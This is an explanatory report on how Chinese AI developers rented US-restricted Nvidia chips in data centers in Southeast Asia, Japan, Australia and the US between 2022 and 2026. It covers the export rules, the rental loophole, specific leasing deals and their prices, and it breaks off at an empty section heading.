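# How Chinese AI Companies Rented Restricted Chips Abroad, 2022 to 2026

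## Why could Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not buy?

In October 2022 the United States began to require a license for sales of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, with a policy of refusing most applications. Chinese companies went on using such chips by renting them in data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere. They sent their programs and data to these chips over the internet, an arrangement called remote access, so they did not need to own the chips or have them in China. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Tan called such rentals perfectly legal, and most of the industry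 agreed because of what the American rules covered and what they left out.

### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of running a neural network. The best known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven, according to Nvidia's specifications. Such chips are rarely used alone. A server is a computer that holds several of them, often eight, connected by links that carry 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the standard connection inside a computer. Servers are mounted in racks, which are metal cabinets with shared power and cooling. In Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, one rack can link 72 chips. A cluster is a group of servers or racks connected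 by a fast network and working on one job.

Training needs a cluster more than any other job does. In training, developers feed a model text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, and training needs several times as much again for intermediate results. Engineers therefore split the model and the data among thousands of chips. After every step, the chips have to exchange and combine their results before the next step can start, so one slow link delays the whole cluster.

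Answering users' questions, which the industry calls inference, requires far fewer chips in one place than training does. Each request can be processed separately, and a copy of the model fits on a handful of servers, so a company can run copies in different buildings or countries. Groups of a few hundred chips in scattered locations are useful for inference but close to useless for training a large model.

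### What the 2022 and 2023 rules controlled

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the two relevant rules, required a license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China or to transfer them within China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added these restrictions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with civilian and military uses. BIS justified the restrictions by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up battlefield decisions, improve weapons design, including for nuclear weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign manufacturers make with American technology, so the rule also covered chips made abroad, including Nvidia's, which are produced in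 Taiwan.

Whether a chip needed a license under the 2022 chip controls depended on where it was going. They required no license for a chip going to Singapore, even if the buyer was the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The exception was a buyer on the Entity List, the BIS list of organizations that need a license to receive US technology and are often refused one.

In October 2023 BIS changed both the definition of a controlled chip and the treatment of Chinese buyers. The earlier definition had combined a chip's speed with the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia had responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower links. The new rule dropped the link speed as a criterion, as The National Law Review (2023) noted. What remained was a measure of computing speed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) called total processing performance (TPP):

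TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so the figure on a data sheet usually includes that doubling already. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and BIS counts only performance without it. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page for a German research computing service, puts the values without sparsity at half, which gives 1,979. The sum is then short:

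1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, and the answer comes out the same.

The strictest control applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP was more than three times that. The control also applied to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) was 5.92 or more. BIS added this test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the same computing power. Exporters could ship some weaker data center chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

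TPP also lets readers compare deals that involve different chips. The National Law Review (2026) puts Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 36,000 TPP. That is about 2.3 times the computing power of one H100, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. A rack of 72 B200s comes to about 164 H100-equivalents.

The conversion helps in judging how much a given rental could do. Tan concludes that the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips used by a Chinese start-up in Indonesia are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt an existing one) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the very largest models but less clear for those just behind them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, and 2,300 B200s would supply more than twice that computing speed.

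### The headquarters test

The other change of 2023 targeted buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public reporting that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and were accessing and operating data centers outside China. So from 17 November 2023, a seller needed a license to send a controlled chip even to an otherwise unrestricted country if it knew the chip was destined for a company that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the rule simply by not asking. The headquarters test applies in the same way to Macau and the other members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

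Under this headquarters test, a Singapore company whose parent is headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese wherever its servers are. BIS gave the example of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China with servers elsewhere. It wanted to prevent Chinese companies from setting up server facilities abroad and training AI models there.

### Where the gap lay

Suppose a Malaysian company with a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore, orders 1,000 H100s. The seller could ship them without a license because Malaysia was not among the countries for which the chips needed one, and neither the buyer nor its parent was Chinese. The company installs the chips and keeps them. It is now an operator, a company that runs a data center or cloud service and sells access to the chips. It then signs a contract with an AI developer in Shanghai, whose engineers log in remotely, upload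 their data, run their training program and download the finished model.

The developer in Shanghai buys computing time on chips that stay in Johor, and no Chinese company buys or takes delivery of a chip. But the EAR controls the export, reexport and transfer of items. The sale of the chips to the operator was lawful when it happened, and nothing in the EAR's text plainly made the later sale of computing time unlawful.

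The 2023 rule required a license for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review pointed out that the rule did not expressly state whether chips were "for" a Chinese company that only received their computing power as a service.

Considerable evidence supported the narrow reading, that rentals fell outside the rule. In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public what additional regulations might be warranted for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting out of computing hardware over a network. This suggests that BIS did not think it had just restricted such rentals. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's guide for clients, stated that the rule did not restrict IaaS providers. BIS's answer to a related question also supported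 this reading. When a commenter asked whether sending a machine out for repair counts as a transfer, BIS replied that it does, but that a technician's visit to the machine does not, provided the authorized user keeps possession and control of it. An operator that rents out time on its own servers likewise keeps possession of them, though how much control it keeps is debatable when one customer rents the whole cluster for years.

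The broad reading relied on the rule's purpose. BIS had named Chinese access to foreign data centers as one of the problems it was addressing, and it objected to the training of AI models, which companies can do as well on rented chips as on their own. In November 2026 BIS adopted this reading and said that the 2023 text had already covered such rentals, though it had not enforced the text that way in the three years since. Tan adds that BIS could have put conditions on remote use in chip export licenses but historically had not.

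The same gap existed inside the United States. A chip that Nvidia sold to a data center in Texas was not exported, so BIS had no export to license, and a Chinese company could rent time on it. Tan thinks some probably did, though there is much less information about it, and suggests that Chinese companies preferred third countries because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence at home. This is an inference about motives, but it would explain why customers sought out capacity in Johor when American cloud companies had plenty to sell.

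### Four ways to use a chip abroad

A Chinese company could use advanced chips outside China through four main arrangements. They differ in who owns the chips, which largely determined whether anyone needed a license under the 2023 rule.

| Arrangement | What the customer pays for | Who owns the chips | US license needed, November 2023 to November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud rental | Time on chips, as needed | The operator | No, on the narrow reading |
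| Compute lease | A stated number of chips, reserved for a fixed term | The operator or another non-Chinese owner | No, on the narrow reading |
| Colocation | Space, power and cooling | The tenant or a third party | Yes if a Chinese tenant bought the servers; no, on the narrow reading, if a non-Chinese third party owned them |
| Foreign subsidiary | The chips themselves | The Chinese company | Yes |

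Most people think of the cloud as hourly rental. Hourly rental suits experiments and uneven demand, but a customer cannot count on finding thousands of chips free in the same place on the day it wants to start a training run. A compute lease avoids this problem by reserving the chips for one customer, usually for years. Tan describes contracts of five to seven years in Southeast Asia.

The narrow reading is also hardest to defend for long leases. An operator with an existing stock of chips and hundreds of customers can reasonably say that it did not buy any chip "for" a particular customer. An operator that first signs a seven-year contract with one Chinese company and then orders exactly the chips the contract calls for has a harder time saying so. The license requirement depended on what the seller knew at the time of export, and a seller that asked such an operator would learn who was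 going to use the chips.

In colocation, the data center supplies the building and someone else supplies the servers, so how the export rules treated it depended on who bought the servers. If the Chinese tenant bought them, the headquarters test applied to the purchase. If a non-Chinese company bought them, placed them in the building and sold the tenant the use of them, the arrangement was in substance a lease with one more party.

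The last route, owning the chips through a subsidiary, was the simplest before November 2023. It is the only one of the four that the headquarters test clearly closed, so Chinese companies had a strong reason to let someone else own the hardware.

### Why the business went to Southeast Asia

American rules partly determined which countries could host the chips. In 2023, BIS extended the license requirement for chips to 43 countries, by the count in a law firm's summary (Mondaq, 2023), including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It was trying to block diversion, the sending of controlled chips to a user or country other than the declared one. Even local operators in these countries had to apply for a license, although BIS presumed approval for most buyers that were not Chinese. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list.

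The need for land and power also influenced where the data centers were built. Ten thousand H100s draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of each server, and large leases involve more chips than that. Singapore had the region's best internet connections and its most established data center industry, but little land and limited power. Its government paused approvals of new data centers in 2019 and resumed them only selectively in 2022. Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had cheaper land and access to a national grid with spare generating capacity. Batam, an Indonesian island and free-trade zone about 20 kilometers from Singapore, had similar advantages on a smaller scale. Both could use Singapore's undersea cables. Thailand, farther away, had industrial land and tax exemptions for investors.

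Distance from China was a minor obstacle. Light in a glass fiber covers the roughly 2,600 kilometers between Singapore and Hong Kong in about 13 milliseconds, and although real cables take longer routes, the delay is small enough for a chatbot. The delay hardly matters for training, because the constant traffic is between chips in the same building. Politics also helped, since all four countries traded heavily with both China and the United States, and none of their governments barred data centers from taking Chinese customers.

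The effect showed up in trade. According to the National Law Review, all four countries regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, while demand inside China plummeted. But these imports are a poor measure of how much Chinese companies rented, because some of the chips probably went on to China illegally and others served different customers. Tan puts American cloud companies' own investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion.

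## How did the renting begin, and how small were the first deals?

The first rentals that journalists uncovered probably took place inside China. In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice recognition company, was paying for access to Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. It cited two employees with direct knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, which reprints the opening of the article. iFlytek could not buy the chips itself. The United States had blacklisted it in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, a commentary from a Washington think tank.

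The Financial Times article also covered SenseTime, a facial recognition company on the same blacklist. SenseTime bought its hardware rather than renting it, using subsidiaries that the US restrictions did not cover, according to *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards.

The A100s that iFlytek rented had probably reached China before October 2022. Trivium China's *Hidden in the cloud* (2023), a newsletter item on the article, described the providers as state-backed cloud companies. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that the reporting gave no evidence of a provider outside China. Private companies were also renting out chips bought before the ban. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company whose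 founders had worked at Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud unit, charged $10 an hour for eight of these A100s, or $1.25 per chip.

Some of the later practices had already begun. An American company, which the Financial Times did not name, was offering Chinese customers time on A100 chips because its lawyers thought the export controls did not limit cloud computing. An executive at a cloud provider in Shenzhen said that many customers approached it through shell companies, which have little business of their own and can hide who is behind them.

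CSET expected more Chinese companies to use foreign clouds if the gap between the chips available abroad and those at home grew large enough, although Chinese rules on sending data out of the country gave them a reason to keep using domestic clouds. The gap did widen. The H100 went on sale at about the time of the ban, so Chinese data centers never built up a lawful stock of it, and in October 2023 BIS cut off the H800 as well.

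### Public tenders for a few servers

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Smaller cloud providers in the United States, Europe and Asia also took Chinese customers.

The best evidence about individual buyers comes from the news agency Reuters. In August 2024 it reported on more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted on public databases over the previous year. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a reprint of the agency's article, puts the number of state-linked institutions seeking restricted American technology or cloud services at 11 or more. Three of those 11 wanted AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and the rest wanted computing power. A companion list from Reuters names the supplier in six of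 the computing cases:

| Customer | Chinese supplier | What the customer sought | Price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Yunda Technology | Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s | 200,000 yuan ($28,000) | Not given |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | Amazon account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 yuan ($12,000) | Not given |
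| Southern University of Science and Technology | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | One server with eight A100s | 196,000 yuan ($27,000) | Four months |
| Tsinghua University | Beijing Parallel Technology | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 yuan ($70,000) | Not given |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology | Cloud account with access to A100s | Not given | Three years |
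| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Not given |

Most of these sums bought very little computing. At AI-Galaxy's price, Tsinghua's budget would have paid for ten servers for about a month. The Fujian college's money would have paid for 4,000 chips for less than two and a half hours, so the size of the cluster in its tender is almost no guide to how much computing it bought. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that nearly all of the tender concerned skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

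USTC's request was far larger than the others, at 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's, so the request came to about 1,260 H100-equivalents. Two months after the tender appeared, the United States put USTC on the Entity List for acquiring American quantum computing technology that could help China's military.

It is doubtful that all of these deals were for chips abroad. Tan says the 11 institutions sought access through clouds in third countries, but Reuters could not identify who supplied the USTC order, and some of the Chinese suppliers may have been selling time on chips already in China. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid about $1.17 per chip-hour, within a few cents of AI-Galaxy's price in Shanghai, which is consistent with the chips being in China. Shenzhen University's Amazon account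 is a clearer case of renting abroad, because nobody could lawfully ship H100s to a data center in China.

The institutions that named AWS all went through Chinese intermediaries rather than dealing with the company directly, but they had published the names of the chips they wanted.

### A broker in Brisbane

For larger jobs, some Chinese developers went to brokers. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers containing H100s. In June 2024 his company installed more than 300 of the servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later they were running AI programs for a company in Beijing. Raffaele Huang reported the deal in the Wall Street Journal that August, and the Law in Action blog post *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* reproduces long excerpts from the article.

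If each server held the usual eight chips, Aw had about 2,400 H100s in one building. That is a small cluster by the standards of the largest American developers, but more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3.

The platforms that Aw and others used kept buyers and sellers anonymous. The two sides agreed on a "smart contract", a program whose terms are recorded in a public digital ledger, where each side appeared only as a string of letters and numbers. The buyer then paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even he might not know who the buyer was, and that Chinese AI companies often added another layer of anonymity by dealing through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

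Lawyers told the Journal that none of the parties was breaking the law, as Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* also reported. Customers still had one commercial reason to hide their identities, because the big American cloud companies check who their customers are, and those checks could make it hard for some Chinese companies to get the newest chips. Anonymity also protected the supply of hardware, because an operator that did not know its own customers could tell a chip seller little that would trigger the license requirement.

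The arrangement also spared the Beijing company the cost of buying the servers it used. Liu reported in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an appliance maker in eastern China ordered a similar number, 300 servers with eight H100s each, for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. That price was for smuggled goods, and Aw's investors probably paid less.

### Hard drives to Malaysia

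*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the most detailed account of an early rental. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data there and set out to train a model.

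Before the flight, the company's engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country.

They carried the data by hand because they thought it was the fastest way. Sending it over the internet, they reckoned, could take months. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, so the time depends on the connection:

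- at 100 megabits a second, about 74 days
- at 1 gigabit a second, about a week

Their estimate therefore makes sense for a slow connection between China and Malaysia, but not for a fast one. The internet would usually have been good enough for a smaller or text-only data set. The engineers also worried about Malaysian customs, so they split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion. On a trip the year before, they had packed all the drives in one.

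The results were much easier to move. The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters. Even at 100 megabits a second, 400 gigabytes would take about nine hours to send. A trained model is small compared with the data used to train it. Renting abroad is practical for training because the developer needs the foreign chips for only a few weeks or months, and can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China.

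American chip controls did not stop this traffic. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times in 2026 that Chinese companies could not import the chips but could export their data, train a model abroad and bring the model back. Wojtaszek has an interest in the business because GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centers in Johor and Batam. But his description matches what the four engineers did.

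#### The company in Kuala Lumpur

The Chinese developer had first used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, the data center's operator asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead. Nvidia and the firms that sell its servers had begun auditing more strictly who was using the chips, and both the developer and the operator thought a local customer might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

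This probably made no legal difference, since the new company still counted as Chinese under the headquarters test and, on the narrow reading, the rental needed no license anyway. The new company helped with audits, because an auditor who asked for a customer list would see a Kuala Lumpur company with Malaysian directors. Nvidia's resellers could keep supplying the data center without learning that a Chinese developer was using the servers.

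Those audits were partly a response to American pressure. *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) describes an interview in which Malaysia's trade minister said American officials were asking the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The officials were mainly worried about servers that arrived in Malaysia and then moved on to China. According to Huang and Lin, tighter enforcement against such shipments was pushing Chinese companies toward renting, because they could take their data to the chips instead of getting hardware across a border.

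Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025, a few days after the article appeared. It was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law or regulations, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. But it called circumventing export controls illegal and promised to help any government that wanted to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

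These statements are consistent only if renting was not circumvention, but the ministry did not say whether renting counted. The servers had stayed in the data center, and the ministry cited no Malaysian law that barred a Chinese company from using them there. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to follow local laws and opposed any attempt to coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

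### Why most deals stayed small

The Brisbane and Malaysian customers each used about 300 servers, and other deals of the period were of similar size. In early 2025, Huang and Lin report, a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company. In the same months, a fund manager bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into that fund in January. He said the managers had promised returns and urged investors to move before the rules tightened.

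The fund's investors took the financial risk by paying for the hardware and hoping to recover their money from rent, as investors had in Brisbane. The customers did not have to finance the servers, though how much they paid in advance is mostly unknown. The fund manager also found Chinese customers before buying the chips, which makes the narrow reading of the 2023 rule harder to defend.

There is less evidence about how long the rentals lasted. The Southern University of Science and Technology's server rental was for four months, and the developer in the hard-drive case seems to have used the Malaysian data center for separate projects in 2024 and 2025. China National Knowledge Infrastructure's three-year account is an exception, though keeping an account open is a much weaker commitment than a lease. Typical contracts at specialized AI cloud companies last two to three years, with five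 at the upper end, according to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Secrecy probably helped keep the deals small. An investor who buys $100 million of servers for one customer needs to believe that the customer will still be paying in three years. An anonymous buyer with a cryptocurrency wallet cannot offer much assurance, and neither can a new company in Kuala Lumpur with an offshore parent. For much larger clusters, operators and their lenders needed a customer they could name and whose finances they could check.

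### ByteDance, the large exception

In June 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, a large, publicly traded American company. The report cited two people with knowledge of the arrangement. The chips were H100s in the United States, and ByteDance was using them to train AI models, according to Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*. This account included no broker or front company.

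Two small American cloud providers turned down requests from ByteDance and China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, because renting them H100s seemed to go against the spirit of the export controls. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for their own data centers in the United States. According to DCD's *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*, Nvidia told The Information that it supported new AI data centers in the country but did not address the reported talks or ByteDance's rental. American cloud providers and a former Nvidia employee said it could be difficult to stop ByteDance from sending the finished models to China.

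A year later Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. They thought ByteDance had some sizeable deals in northern Virginia, but that most of the growth was in Southeast Asia, above all in Johor. They expected the largest site there to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year. The chips in 300 servers with eight H100s each draw about 1.7 megawatts, or perhaps 3.4 with cooling and other equipment, so the Johor site would have more than 170 times the power capacity of the Brisbane cluster. These are analysts' estimates and forecasts, and Oracle and ByteDance may not have used the whole site for AI chips. Even if the estimates are several times too high, ByteDance was renting far more than anyone else in this period.

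At the end of 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance denies reported $7 billion plan for Nvidia chips* (2024) described the money as a budget for overseas cloud services, and Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* also described it as rent. A ByteDance spokesperson called the claims about chip purchases inaccurate, which leaves open whether the company planned to rent on that scale. By March 2026, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. That is about 15 times as many chips as Aw had installed in Brisbane.

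## How do the later leases work, and what do they cost?

The 36,000 chips that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance would cost about $2.5 billion, and someone has to pay much of that before ByteDance can use any of them. In 2024, a former bitcoin miner with the right investors could pay for a few hundred servers. The contracts of 2025 and 2026 involved far larger sums, so the parties had to agree on who would buy the chips, who would finance them and who would take the loss if the US government changed the rules.

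### Finding the customer before buying the chips

Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for around $100 million. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 2,300 chips, or roughly $43,000 each. Indosat bought the racks after it had secured a customer in Shanghai, according to PC Gamer's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation that traced the purchase. The customer was INF Tech, a start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, although PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China".

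Indosat is an established company that could probably find other uses for 2,300 chips if INF Tech left. Aolani Cloud had far fewer resources. It started in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company and had leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which also draws on the Journal's reporting. An Aolani spokesperson said the company was running roughly $100 million worth of hardware. The new plan called for 500 racks worth about 25 times as much.

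Aolani was to own and operate the new cluster. The first payments had already been made, but it was unclear who was funding the expansion. ByteDance is the most likely funder, since Aolani had only $100 million of hardware and would struggle to borrow $2.5 billion without a large customer's money or commitment. If ByteDance paid for most of the chips, Aolani's ownership would be largely a formality, though still necessary because of the headquarters test.

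Aolani's $2.5 billion for 500 racks works out to $5 million each, while Indosat paid about $3.1 million each for 32 racks of the same kind. Larger orders normally cost less per rack, so the $2.5 billion probably includes other equipment, such as networking and storage.

Aivres, which builds servers in Silicon Valley, supplied the racks in both deals. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for China's military. Nvidia said its compliance and finance teams cleared every cloud partner before the partner received any chips.

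### Datasection's contracts

Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software into AI data centers, has published the most detailed terms. Its shares trade on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and it announces its large orders to investors. On 4 July 2025 it announced that it was buying 625 servers with 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka Prefecture. Six days later, in Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025), it reported a contract for their use at $135.342 million a year. Dividing the fee by the number of chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives the price:

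$135,342,000 ÷ (5,000 × 8,760) = $3.09 per chip-hour

The contract runs for three years, and Datasection alone can extend it for another two at the same annual fee. If rents have fallen by then, Datasection can hold the customer to the old price, and if they have risen, it can let the contract end and rent the chips to someone else for more.

Datasection paid $272 million for the servers, so the fees repay that sum in about two years. Over the full three years, the fees leave about $134 million, or $1.02 per chip-hour, for the building, electricity, staff, financing and profit. Any income from the fourth and fifth years comes from servers that the customer has already paid for.

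Datasection described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. According to Wccftech, the Financial Times identified it as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. Barron's also named Tencent as a client, citing one such person. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

A second contract followed in October 2025, for a data center in Sydney. It was worth $266 million a year until the two sides switched from B200s to B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. In December, Datasection raised the annual fee to $297 million and added a one-off setup fee of $74 million (*Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order*, 2025). The term was again three years, with the same two-year option. The site was to have 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, which Datasection was buying from the manufacturer Inventec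 (Lee and Chen, *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*). With the setup fee spread over three years, the price comes to $3.67 per chip-hour.

The widely reported value of more than $1.2 billion matches the Osaka contract plus the first version of the Sydney contract ($406 million and $800 million over three years). With the December changes, the two contracts total about $1.37 billion.

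Both clusters were built to meet one customer's needs. Datasection said in a Japanese press release, *アジア最大級の日本初となる NVIDIA B200 搭載 AIスーパークラスターの構築を発表* (2025), that it was building the Osaka cluster at the request of a prospective customer. The Sydney setup fee paid for a cluster for that customer's exclusive use. Such arrangements are the hardest to reconcile with the narrow reading of the 2023 rule. Datasection said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips, according to ServerNews' Russian summary of the Financial Times article, *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*.

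#### The company in the middle

Datasection sold the computing power through NowNaw Japan instead of signing with the customer directly. NowNaw is a Tokyo company that one person controls with 90 percent of the shares. Its share capital was 10 million yen, or about $70,000, while the Osaka contract alone brought in almost 2,000 times that every year. NowNaw keeps its accounts confidential and may be worth more than its share capital, but it probably could not pay Datasection out of its own funds if the customer stopped paying.

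In September 2025 the same customer asked for more chips quickly, before the Osaka site was ready. Datasection found them at another AI infrastructure company, which it has not named. Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025), a notice in Japanese, describes the deal as a six-month contract that renewed automatically and brought in $25.8 million in October. By early 2026 the monthly fee averaged $33.2 million. At the Osaka price, that would pay for almost 15,000 chips, about as many as the Osaka and Sydney clusters were to have together. This is a rough estimate, because the unnamed company may have supplied a different chip at a different price.

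The unnamed company sold the computing power to Datasection through Inno Japan, which NowNaw had set up, and Datasection resold it to the customer through NowNaw. In August 2026 Datasection withdrew from this part of the business, with effect from 1 April, and NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million. The two companies based the sum on the gross profit Datasection could have expected over the remaining 18 months, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026). At $33.2 million a month, revenue over that period would have been almost $600 million, so Datasection's margin on reselling was about 6 percent, much lower than on renting out its own chips.

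### Renting only the building

In Johor and Batam, DayOne sells colocation by the megawatt, and tenants supply their own servers. Most contracts last 10 to 15 years, much longer than a chip lease, because a building outlasts several generations of chips. They are "take-or-pay" contracts, in which the tenant owes the fee even if it leaves the space empty. DayOne generally passes on the cost of each tenant's electricity.

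These details come from DayOne's October 2026 application to sell shares in the United States. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes the application at length in *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). DayOne earned 69.2 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one unnamed company with a leading short-video platform, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. The Information identified the company as ByteDance. Oracle was the second-largest customer, at about 15 percent of revenue.

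By September 2026, ByteDance had committed to 838 megawatts at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, well over a third of the capacity DayOne's customers had booked. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted the space for video services and online shopping, which can run largely on ordinary servers, so the total is a poor measure of how many restricted chips ByteDance uses there.

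Any restricted chips at these sites probably belong to someone else, perhaps Oracle. According to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of another Financial Times report, Oracle has several data centers in Malaysia that serve ByteDance. If some of those data centers are in DayOne's buildings, part of Oracle's 15 percent also depends on ByteDance.

Chinese companies apparently wanted to own more of the hardware. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for permission to put 1.12 million H200s, an improved version of the H100, in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

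DayOne also has to spend heavily before the rent comes in. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that the company spent $3.11 billion on land, equipment and construction in the first half of 2026, about six times its revenue. Its operations brought in only $14 million in cash. It made up the difference with loans, which had reached $4.4 billion by the end of June, and with money from investment firms such as Coatue and Hillhouse.

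### What a chip costs per hour

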